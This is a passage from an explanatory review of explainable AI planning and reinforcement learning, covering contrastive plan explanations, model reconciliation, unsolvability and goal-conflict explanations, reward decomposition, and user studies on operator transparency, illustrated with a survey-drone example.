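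For the rover, the study suggests that the task analysis should record when each item matters. On flat, familiar ground, the engineer may need only the rover's position and confirmation that nothing is wrong. When a wheel slips near a crater, the terrain, the battery and the next movement all become urgent. A fixed list for the engineer would give too much information in the first case or make the important part hard to find in the second. Chen and colleagues, who developed SAT, partly recognized this when they argued in 2018 that information should change with the situation and suit the operator's role, as Senaratne and colleagues note.

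To manage the changes, eleven participants wanted the interface to predict when the robot would need help and bring the important information to their attention. Nine wanted to be able to ask a robot for explanations, such as why it was doing one thing rather than another. Being able to ask leaves more control with the operator. An interface that filters information by importance may hide the crucial item when the robot has failed to recognize a problem, so it should probably always show a basic overview.

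### No direct comparison yet

None of the papers behind these frameworks reports an experiment comparing them directly, so the case for using them in sequence rests on argument.

Related experiments address narrower questions. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* had 100 people watch replays of real drives in Las Vegas online and answer questions from a version of SAGAT adapted for explainable AI. Researchers can therefore use this kind of test with recordings from public roads as well as in simulators. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator, measuring performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Such comparisons can show which explanation works better for a task, but not which framework would have led a designer to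 choose it.

Researchers could compare the frameworks directly by giving three design teams the same rover and the same number of days, with a different framework for each team. Engineers and scientists would then use the displays in simulated missions with planted faults, such as a rock misclassified in shadow or a battery that drains too fast. The researchers would count how many bad plans each group stopped and how many good ones it rejected. Someone outside all three teams should write any SAGAT questions, because questions drawn from the SAFE-AI team's own task analysis would unfairly favor the display built from that analysis.

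## How can an agent explain its plan and the constraints on it?

Suppose a survey drone has to photograph a flood embankment. The operator expects a direct flight of nine minutes, but the agent proposes a detour that takes twelve. The direct route passes over a stadium, and the authorities have closed the airspace above it for the next ten minutes. The agent's records include the closure, but the operator hasn't heard about it.

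A map of the detour shows where the drone will go but doesn't explain the extra three minutes. The operator needs to know what is wrong with the direct flight. An agent can work this out if it has a planning model, a formal description of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs.

### Testing the operator's alternative

"Why the detour and not the direct flight?" is a contrastive question, because it names an alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions by planning again with the alternative as a requirement. If Π is the planning model and φ is the requirement, they write the new problem as Π × φ. Any plan that solves it also solves the original problem and satisfies φ. The process runs like this:

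1. The operator selects a question, here "Why doesn't the plan use the direct route?"
2. The software adds the requirement "use the direct route" to the model.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The display puts the two plans side by side with their costs, and highlights every action that the planner has added, removed or rescheduled.
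6. The operator accepts one of the plans or asks another question.

The drone's new plan is to wait ten minutes for the airspace to reopen and then fly for nine. The direct route is therefore possible, but the drone would arrive after 19 minutes instead of 12. If the closure lasted all day, no plan could meet the requirement, and the agent would answer that the direct flight is impossible. A fuller comparison could list measures such as time and battery use separately.

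Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 151 were contrastive questions about a particular decision. In the most common type, with 75 examples, participants asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

Planning again usually takes little extra time. In a test with 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems, the median delay was under four seconds for every problem, but the planner found no answer to 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. It failed most often on questions that required it to leave out an action (30 of 120), which were also the ones people had asked most often.

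A planner that runs out of time has not proved that the alternative is impossible. The display should use different wording for "no direct flight is possible" and "no direct flight found in three minutes". An operator who mistakes a timeout for an impossibility may give up a good route.

The operator's alternative is sometimes better than the agent's plan. Planners often stop at a good plan because finding the best one would take too long, and an extra requirement can steer them away from a poor choice. In the test, one question cut a delivery plan from about 256 time units to 171. The operator may therefore be right to doubt a plan even when the agent's model is correct.

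Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to use the software to understand a plan for warehouse robots. Ten saw the highlighted comparison with costs, and ten saw the two plans without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study tested the highlighting, not the value of contrastive explanation. Some participants wanted to see the rules behind the plan. The drone's operator might want that too, because the comparison shows a ten-minute wait but leaves out the stadium.

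### Correcting what the operator believes

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a good plan looks wrong to a person whose model of the situation differs from the agent's. In model reconciliation, the agent explains its plan by correcting the person's model just enough for the plan to make sense.

Let M_A be the agent's model and M_O the operator's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent's plan π needs explaining when

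C(π, M_A) = C*(M_A), but C(π, M_O) > C*(M_O).

The plan π is the best one in the agent's model, M_A, but not in the operator's model, M_O. An explanation is a set of corrections that moves M_O closer to M_A. It is complete if π is the best plan in the corrected model M′, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′). The minimally complete explanation is the smallest such set of corrections.

In the operator's model, the detour takes 12 minutes and the best plan, the direct flight, takes 9. Once the operator learns of the closure, the direct flight takes 19 minutes and the detour becomes the best plan. Telling the operator about the closure is enough to explain the detour, even if the operator's and agent's models also differ about a new charging pad at the base.

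Sometimes one fact isn't enough. Suppose the operator also knows a river route that takes 11 minutes, but not that a crane now blocks it:

| What the operator learns | Direct | River | Detour | Best route in the operator's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 11 | 12 | Direct |
| The closure | 19 | 11 | 12 | River |
| The crane | 9 | Impossible | 12 | Direct |
| The closure and the crane | 19 | Impossible | 12 | Detour |

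The agent has to mention both the closure and the crane, but can still leave out the charging pad. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. Listing every difference between the models would include the charging pad and, in a real system, perhaps dozens of other irrelevant facts. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan would leave out the closure and the crane, because the drone won't fly either of those routes.

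However, the smallest explanation may stop being enough once the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To understand why the robot tucks its arm, a person needs to learn only that driving requires it. But if they later find out that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a separate crouching step. A more durable explanation would be longer, because it would include from the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

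Finding the smallest set can also be slow, because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional difference between the models. Ten differences give 1,024 sets. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An operator waiting to approve a flight would need a faster approximation, which might include an unnecessary fact or miss a necessary one.

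The agent can instead choose a plan that already makes sense to the operator. For the drone, this would mean waiting to fly the direct route, which would add seven minutes.

### Do people understand these corrections?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation in a follow-up paper with the same main title. In a mock search-and-rescue task, 27 participants played a commander whose map might be out of date because of rubble. A robot proposed a route on each of 12 maps, and participants judged whether it was the best route or merely a workable one. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation.

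Participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the route correctly afterward. When the route was already the best on their own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. People can't always tell that a plan is the best one even when they have all the relevant facts, so an agent that explains only the differences between its model and theirs will leave some questions unanswered. Comparing the plan with an alternative would help these people more than another correction to the map.

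The study also found that the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while plans that needed no explanation cost 16.

In a separate experiment, participants took the robot's part and explained its routes to a teammate. The 12 people who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available tended to list every difference between the maps. Another ten, who were also told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People evidently tended not to keep explanations short unless asked, although these maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

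These results are encouraging, but the study didn't include the most dangerous case, in which the robot proposes an impossible route, so it couldn't show whether explanations help people reject one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the study didn't test whether that trust matched the robot's reliability.

Model reconciliation could make an operator's judgement worse, because it changes the operator's beliefs to match the agent's. If the authorities have reopened the airspace early and the agent's records are out of date, the explanation will replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to dispute the explanation and have the agent's model changed instead. The display could make this easier by showing the source and time of the closure notice.

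### When no plan exists

Suppose the closure lasts all day, and the operator has told the agent to avoid the detour because it passes a school. No route is left. The message "no solution" would be correct but not help the operator decide what to change.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, explain such failures by finding a step that every plan would need but that the agent can't carry out. Their method relies on simplified versions of the problem:

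1. The software starts with a version that leaves out many details, and adds them back until no plan exists. For the drone, the detail that makes the problem impossible is the closure.
2. It returns to the previous version, where plans still existed, and looks for subgoals that all of them share. Without the detour, every plan has to pass the stadium before it reaches the embankment.
3. It restores the missing detail and finds the first subgoal that the drone can no longer reach, which is passing the stadium.

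The display can then show that, without the detour, the drone would have to cross the stadium's airspace, which is closed today. The operator can either allow the detour or postpone the survey.

Sreedharan and colleagues showed people a dialogue in which one person explains to another why a delivery plan won't work, and asked which explanation they preferred. Of 39 participants, about 95 per cent preferred a concise explanation to a list of three plans and how each failed. In a separate group of 60, about three-quarters chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, and 44 per cent also wanted an example of a failed plan. The drone's display could follow this by drawing the direct route up to the edge of the closed area. But participants only chose the explanation they liked, so the study doesn't show which one they understood best.

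*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to problems that combine separate choices with continuously changing quantities. This matters for drones, whose batteries drain gradually.

### Goals that conflict with each other

More often, the agent can achieve only some of the operator's goals. Suppose the operator also wants pictures of a bridge and a quarry near the embankment. The embankment takes 16 minutes to survey, the bridge 14 and the quarry 12. The drone can fly for 51 minutes before it reaches its battery reserve. The direct route takes 18 minutes there and back, which leaves 33 for the surveys, while the detour takes 24 and leaves 27.

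| Surveys | Minutes needed | Possible by the direct route (33 left)? | Possible by the detour (27 left)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment and bridge | 30 | Yes | No |
| Embankment and quarry | 28 | Yes | No |
| Bridge and quarry | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 42 | No | No |

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, look for minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. On the direct route, the only such set contains all three surveys, so the operator can drop whichever matters least. On the detour, the embankment conflicts with both the bridge and the quarry, so the operator must give up either the embankment or both of the others. The closure therefore reduces the combinations of surveys the drone can complete, as well as delaying it by three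 minutes, and a display that showed only the delay would hide this.

Suppose the agent plans to survey the bridge and the quarry, and the operator asks why it left out the embankment. The agent can answer that every possible plan that includes the embankment leaves out both the bridge and the quarry. Eifler and colleagues consider such an answer stronger than a single alternative plan, which may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. For example, a replanned flight might also return along a different road, and the operator could waste time wondering why.

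Goals can include preferences about how the agent does a task. In a delivery example from *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), keeping one truck off a certain road prevents two packages from traveling in the same truck. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al.) extended the method to conditions written in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, such as surveying the bridge before the quarry.

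Goal combinations and conflicts multiply quickly as goals are added. One planning task with 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts, too many for anyone to read. If the agent answers one question at a time, it needs only the conflicts that involve the goal in question. Answering this way also takes less computation.

### Asking in ordinary language

The 19-goal task comes from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to translate between people and planning software. One model turns the user's question into a formal query. Another can turn a new wish, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a logical formula that the planner treats as a goal. A third puts the formal answer into ordinary language, and a fourth suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of any. The planner still produces the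 plans, and separate software finds the conflicts.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared this system with fixed menus and template answers. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, in which there wasn't time for every activity. Each activity was worth a number of points, and the highest possible total was 27:

| | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
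| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, although people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions with it, partly because one question, such as whether any other activity would fit, could trigger several formal queries. People who asked the language models more questions tended to score higher, but they may have been more motivated.

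The researchers checked 100 of the translated questions and found 91 correct. Most of the errors made the system ask for unnecessary clarification or answer without consulting the planning software. The study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones outperform, so such errors are probably rarer now.

More serious errors could occur in the parts that the study didn't evaluate. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone had the same task, and they didn't measure whether the final explanations were accurate. Suppose the drone's operator types "keep away from the school until the children have left", and the model translates this as a ban on flying near the school all day. The planner will correctly report that the detour is impossible, but the operator won't know that the mistranslation ruled it out. Showing the rule as "no flights near the school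 before 15:30" and asking the operator to confirm it would catch many such mistakes.

### What movement can reveal

A robot can also convey information through its movement. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) credits Dragan and colleagues (2013) with first distinguishing predictable from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the shortest or most efficient path. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

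Being predictable can conflict with making the destination clear early. Suppose the bridge and the quarry lie close together as seen from the base. A straight flight to the bridge is predictable, but for the first few minutes the drone could be heading for either. If it starts by swinging wide on the bridge's side, away from the quarry, the pilot of another aircraft can tell sooner where it is going, but the flight is longer.

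*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the path, g* is the true goal, and P is the probability that an observer assigns to that goal after seeing the path so far. The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement because an early clue is more useful. Both integrals run from the start of the movement to the end.

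A simple version uses four moments with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the observer's probabilities for the bridge might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a legibility of 5.8 / 10 = 0.58. On the curved path, they might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which gives 8 / 10 = 0.8.

Legibility does little for the operator in the detour example, who already knows where the drone is going. The detour is unpredictable to someone who hasn't heard about the airspace closure, and the drone can't reveal the closure through its movement. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot yield or request clarification when its motion can't resolve an ambiguity. For the drone, sending a message about the closure before take-off would be even better.

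### What these methods depend on

All the planning explanations above require an explicit model that software can change and solve again. If nobody had entered the closure into the model, the planner would have proposed the direct flight and there would have been nothing to explain. Agents that learned their behaviour from examples often have no explicit model, and a language-model agent can write out a plan without such a model.

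The methods differ in what they assume about the operator. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 method assumes that the operator's model is known and that the operator can find the best plan in it as well as the planner could. Sreedharan and colleagues' method doesn't need the operator's exact model, but it assumes that this model is a simplified version of the agent's. It therefore doesn't account for an operator who knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the match has been cancelled.

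Krarup and colleagues avoid guessing because the operator supplies the alternative. But the operator has to think of a useful question and can ask only about things named in the model. If the model contains nothing about noise, the operator can't directly ask for a quieter route, but could still rule out the noisy roads one by one.

Even if an agent guesses the operator's model perfectly, that may not determine which explanation it should give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

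An agent could estimate what an operator knows by recording which notices they have opened, although people forget notices or click past them. When the agent is unsure whether the operator knows about the closure, it should probably mention it. Reading a familiar fact takes a few seconds, but an operator who doesn't know about the closure could override the detour and send the drone over a full stadium.

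## How can an agent explain its costs and rewards?

Suppose a survey drone can take either of two routes to a bridge. Route A goes around a town and route B goes over it. The planner gives A a score of −8 and B a score of −10, where higher is better, so the drone takes A. An operator who sees only these totals learns which route the agent prefers, but not why it is going the long way round. Splitting the scores into their parts answers that:

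| | Route A | Route B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Battery | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Safety | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Total | −8 | −10 | +2 |

Route A is slower and uses more battery, but its advantage in safety outweighs both losses.

The drone could arrive at the same totals for very different reasons. Suppose the designers also gave it a bonus of up to 5 points for a strong radio signal. If both routes scored −6 for safety and only A earned the bonus, the totals would still be −8 and −10. The drone would then be taking a detour to get a better radio signal, and the operator might well want to overrule it.

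Scores matter only when both routes are allowed. If a no-fly zone closed route B, the agent would have to explain that constraint instead.

### Reward decomposition

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) developed this kind of explanation for agents that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Many such agents learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less. In a racing game, a single Q-value can't show whether a car swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle.

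Designers often build a reward from meaningful parts, then add them together before the agent receives them. The reward for one agent that played the computer game Dota 2 combined more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate, so that

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c stands for each type of reward. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the software subtracts their values component by component:

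Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The last column of the route table is such a comparison, with the choice of route as the action.

An operator can read three differences at a glance, but probably not a dozen. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the drone, the disadvantages add up to 2 + 1 = 3. The software adds up the advantages, largest first, until the total exceeds 3. Safety alone is worth 5, so the display needs to mention only safety.

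A second set, made up of disadvantages, shows why the agent needs every advantage in the first. Suppose a different pair of routes gives these differences: safety +4, privacy +3, signal +1, time −5 and battery −1. The disadvantages total 6, so safety alone isn't enough to outweigh them, but safety and privacy together make 7. Without privacy, the smaller of the two, only 4 points remain. The software then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that totals more than 4, which is time by itself. The operator can see that safety and privacy justify the choice, and that the extra time would have outweighed safety alone.

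An explanation that gives only "safety" as the reason, without the other numbers, doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the operator of the first drone knows that the town's streets are nearly empty at dawn, and so would halve route B's safety penalty from 6 to 3. Route B's total would rise to −7 and beat route A. A display that gave the two-point margin as well as the main reason would make such a correction easier to spot.

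### Finding out what an agent is really pursuing

Juozapaitis and colleagues used the method on agents that learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents gained 100 points for a safe landing, lost 100 for a crash, and lost points for using fuel. They also received shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for behavior such as flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. Two of the three learning methods produced agents that consistently landed safely. But the components showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all their decisions, even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

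The successful landings did not reveal this. It could matter if the situation changed, for example if debris on the pad made a slow, accurate approach the wrong choice.

The third method, HRA, produced an agent that preferred to crash. The components showed that the agent did nothing instead of firing its engine because it expected to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. This happened partly because HRA learns each component as though the agent will go on to pursue that type of reward alone, so the sum can include rewards that the agent will never collect together.

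In a simpler test on a grid of squares, for example, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent expected to collect some gold as well if it waited, but its policy never led it to the gold. A bar chart of these components would show what the agent expected, but would mislead anyone who took it as a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

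Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They proved that this produces the correct component values if the agent can store a separate value for every action in every state. Most real problems have too many states for that and need a neural network to estimate the values, which the proof doesn't cover. In the grid test, though, the estimates came very close to the true values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy alongside the value estimates.

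### Do reward bars help people understand an agent?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack before seeing it. One group got no explanation. Another saw reward bars, which showed how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. A third saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both.

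At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, though it would never choose to hit a friendly unit if it had an alternative. During training it had sometimes attacked at random to explore, and its learning method included the resulting penalties in its estimates. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. This may be the study's most useful result for a supervisor, although most people who saw the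 bars missed the fault.

The explanations did not always help people predict the agent's next move. At one decision point, where the weight the agent gave to its own health was crucial, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

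At four decision points, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so people who don't need them aren't distracted. That would suit the drone's operator, who could open the bars when a route looked odd, but it wouldn't help with a bad route that looked normal.

The saliency maps require extra caution. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations people draw from such maps are often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. They tested some of these explanations on agents that play Atari games and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

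### Trade-offs between whole plans

Reward bars compare individual actions in points, but an operator approving a flight usually wants to compare complete plans in minutes or expected collisions. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) provides this kind of comparison for a robot that delivers packages inside a building. The robot tries to minimize its overall cost, which is a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into people's offices.

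The software starts from the plan with the lowest overall cost. For each objective, it then looks for an alternative that does noticeably better on that objective while giving up as little as possible on the others. It reports what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the agent judged the improvement not worth the loss. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would mean 0.4 more collisions on average. If no plan could improve an objective, the software reports that the objective's value is already the best possible.

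The alternative has to be different enough to be informative, since the operator would learn very little from a route that is one second faster. Some objectives, such as intrusiveness, also lack a natural unit, so the display counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" instead of giving a total of, say, 7 points.

An operator can work out the agent's priorities from such a comparison. If the two routes are equally intrusive, a robot that takes five minutes longer to avoid 0.4 collisions is treating one collision as at least as bad as 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 minutes of delay. That figure may be far too low for a robot carrying glassware, and the operator can object to it without seeing the weights.

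Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations online with 99 people, after excluding seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel, and judged whether each of three delivery plans was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw each plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw trade-off explanations, with one to three alternatives.

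The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is, but the published coefficients can be turned into approximate chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
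| The robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people would have missed more than half of the plans based on the wrong priorities. They were about as confident in those cases as in the others, so an operator's doubts would be a poor guide to when to look more closely.

The study probably overstates how much the explanations would help in practice. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator to add up the costs of the alternatives the explanations gave them, whereas few operators could put a dollar value on a collision.

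### Explaining the reward function itself

Comparing two routes explains only one choice, so to predict what the agent will do somewhere new, the operator needs to understand its reward function, the rule that assigns rewards. Designers often write it as R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φ is a feature of the situation, such as distance from people, and each w is that feature's weight.

Understanding this rule also helps people correct it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) considers robots that learn a person's preferences by interacting with that person. A person who can see what the robot has learned incorrectly can teach it more efficiently.

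An agent can explain its rewards by showing people its whole reward function. Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation for reward functions with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward was effective for both simple and complex functions, but giving people all or nearly all of it increased their workload. People also had a higher workload and understood the reward less well when the function had more features.

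Abstractions, which group related features, worked better than every other approach except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions also reduced workload and people rated them more highly. For the drone, an abstraction might replace separate weights for roads, footpaths, playgrounds and car parks with "avoid places where people gather".

*Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Sanneman, 2023), describes experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents carried them out. These too suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were promising, but the choice of abstraction mattered. For example, "Avoid places where people gather" would be a poor abstraction for an operator whose main worry is flying over traffic.

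Even specialists have trouble judging a reward function by reading it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested whether practitioners could pick the reward functions that would lead to better behaviour. When they saw only the functions, they succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average, and 55 per cent of them did no better than random choice. Their success rate rose to 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of behaviours matched a person's. Adding a visual display raised it to 95 per cent. Three people chose perfectly from the functions alone, so some experts may not need the help, but a drone operator probably would.

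### Compressing the explanation

How much detail should an abstraction keep? Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem of data compression. Let X be the features that determine the reward, such as a square's position on a map, and Y the reward there. Z is the simplified version that the person sees, such as a map that uses one colour for several squares. The software chooses Z to maximize

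I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The first term, informativeness, is how much the coloured map reveals about the rewards. The second, complexity, is how much it reveals about which square is which. A larger β penalises complexity more and so produces a simpler map.

Suppose a map has eight squares, two each with rewards of −9, −7, 1 and 3, and the drone is equally likely to visit any of them:

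| Colours on the map | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Two: bad squares and good squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two: west and east, each with the same mix of rewards | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Four: one for each reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Eight: one for each square | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is the error that remains after the person's best possible guess at each square's reward from its colour. With β = 0.5, the four-colour map scores 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The eight-colour map scores 0.5, because its extra detail adds no information about the rewards.

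Bits don't reflect how serious a mistake is, so Sanneman and colleagues judge their abstractions by the size of the error, which they call distortion. Going from one colour to two good ones adds one bit of informativeness, and so does going from two to four. But the first step cuts distortion from 26 to 1 and the second only from 1 to 0, so a busy operator might well settle for two colours.

Researchers tested the idea in two online experiments. In the first, 51 people saw simplified maps of two 5 × 5 grids, with one to eight coloured regions. In one grid the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. Some maps grouped squares by row or column instead of by reward, which let the researchers raise the distortion without changing the complexity. In the second experiment, 47 people collected coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they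 were. The researchers excluded six people from the first analysis and two from the second.

Participants ranked features by importance, chose the best path they could, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The path score was

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward).

If the best path earns 10 points, the worst −10 and the person's path 6, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

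The results below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If the theory is right, those with distortion should be negative and those with complexity positive:

| Task | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, steady rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
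| Colours, uneven rewards | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Distortion is strongly linked to poor understanding in the grids. Complexity is more weakly linked to workload, though this link became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the two tasks and accounted for individual differences.

The path scores may have failed in the colour experiment because some people found the best path by luck. The coloured explanation was also separate from the grid where people chose the path, so they had to translate between the two. The separation is a reason to draw a drone's rewards on the map that its operator already uses.

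In principle, designers could use these results to set the level of detail. They would decide how much workload an operator can accept, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the abstraction with the least distortion at that complexity. There isn't enough evidence to set those numbers yet. According to the version published in 2024, Sanneman and colleagues recruited enough people for at least three responses to each of 15 kinds of map. Participants also had no time limit, unlike an operator with several drones in the air. The exact method slows down considerably as the number of squares grows, although faster approximations exist.

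### Rewards without meaningful parts

All these explanations depend on components the operator understands. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes designers splitting the reward into such components before the agent starts learning. This is easy when the reward was built from terms for time, battery and safety, but many agents already in use have a single combined score.

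Language models can split a reward into components if it is written as code. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a model receives the code and a short description of the system, then rewrites the code to return each component separately, with a short name. Designers can check that the components always add up to the original reward, but this check wouldn't catch a misleading name, such as "safety" for a component that only measures distance from buildings.

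Other software can look for the parts itself. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a method that searches for parts of the reward that an agent can pursue without also collecting the others. Time and battery use would be hard to separate this way, because a longer flight usually increases both. The method doesn't guarantee that a part will match an idea the operator already has, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

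Learned rewards are even harder to explain. If an agent infers its reward from thousands of examples of what people preferred, the result may be a neural network with no term for safety. Sanneman and colleagues' compression method doesn't need named components, but it still has to group features that a person can recognize, such as places on a map.

The agent could instead show the situations it expects its actions to lead to. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found 16 works that explain actions through the states an agent expects to reach, compared with 10 that use expected rewards. A drone could show that route A probably brings it to the bridge at 14:10 with 35 per cent of its battery left, and that route B gets it there four minutes sooner but crosses a crowded market. The operator can then judge the routes by their own priorities, although the display doesn't reveal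 which priorities the drone uses.

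## Does showing operators more improve their decisions?

More transparent displays usually help people judge an agent's proposals, but the clearest gain is that people accept more of the good ones. The evidence that they also reject more of the bad ones is mixed. The effect depends on the operator's job, so van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the 17 studies in their review by what participants had to do:

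| Operator's task | Studies | What more transparency did |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly more correct decisions, with no extra workload; mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise the agent and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance and lower workload; situation awareness the same or better |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | No clear pattern, and very little data on performance |

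The overall trend is positive, but twelve of the studies (71 per cent) used participants who were not experts in the job, typically students or local residents. Samples ranged from 10 people to 176. The studies also reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

### Judging proposals

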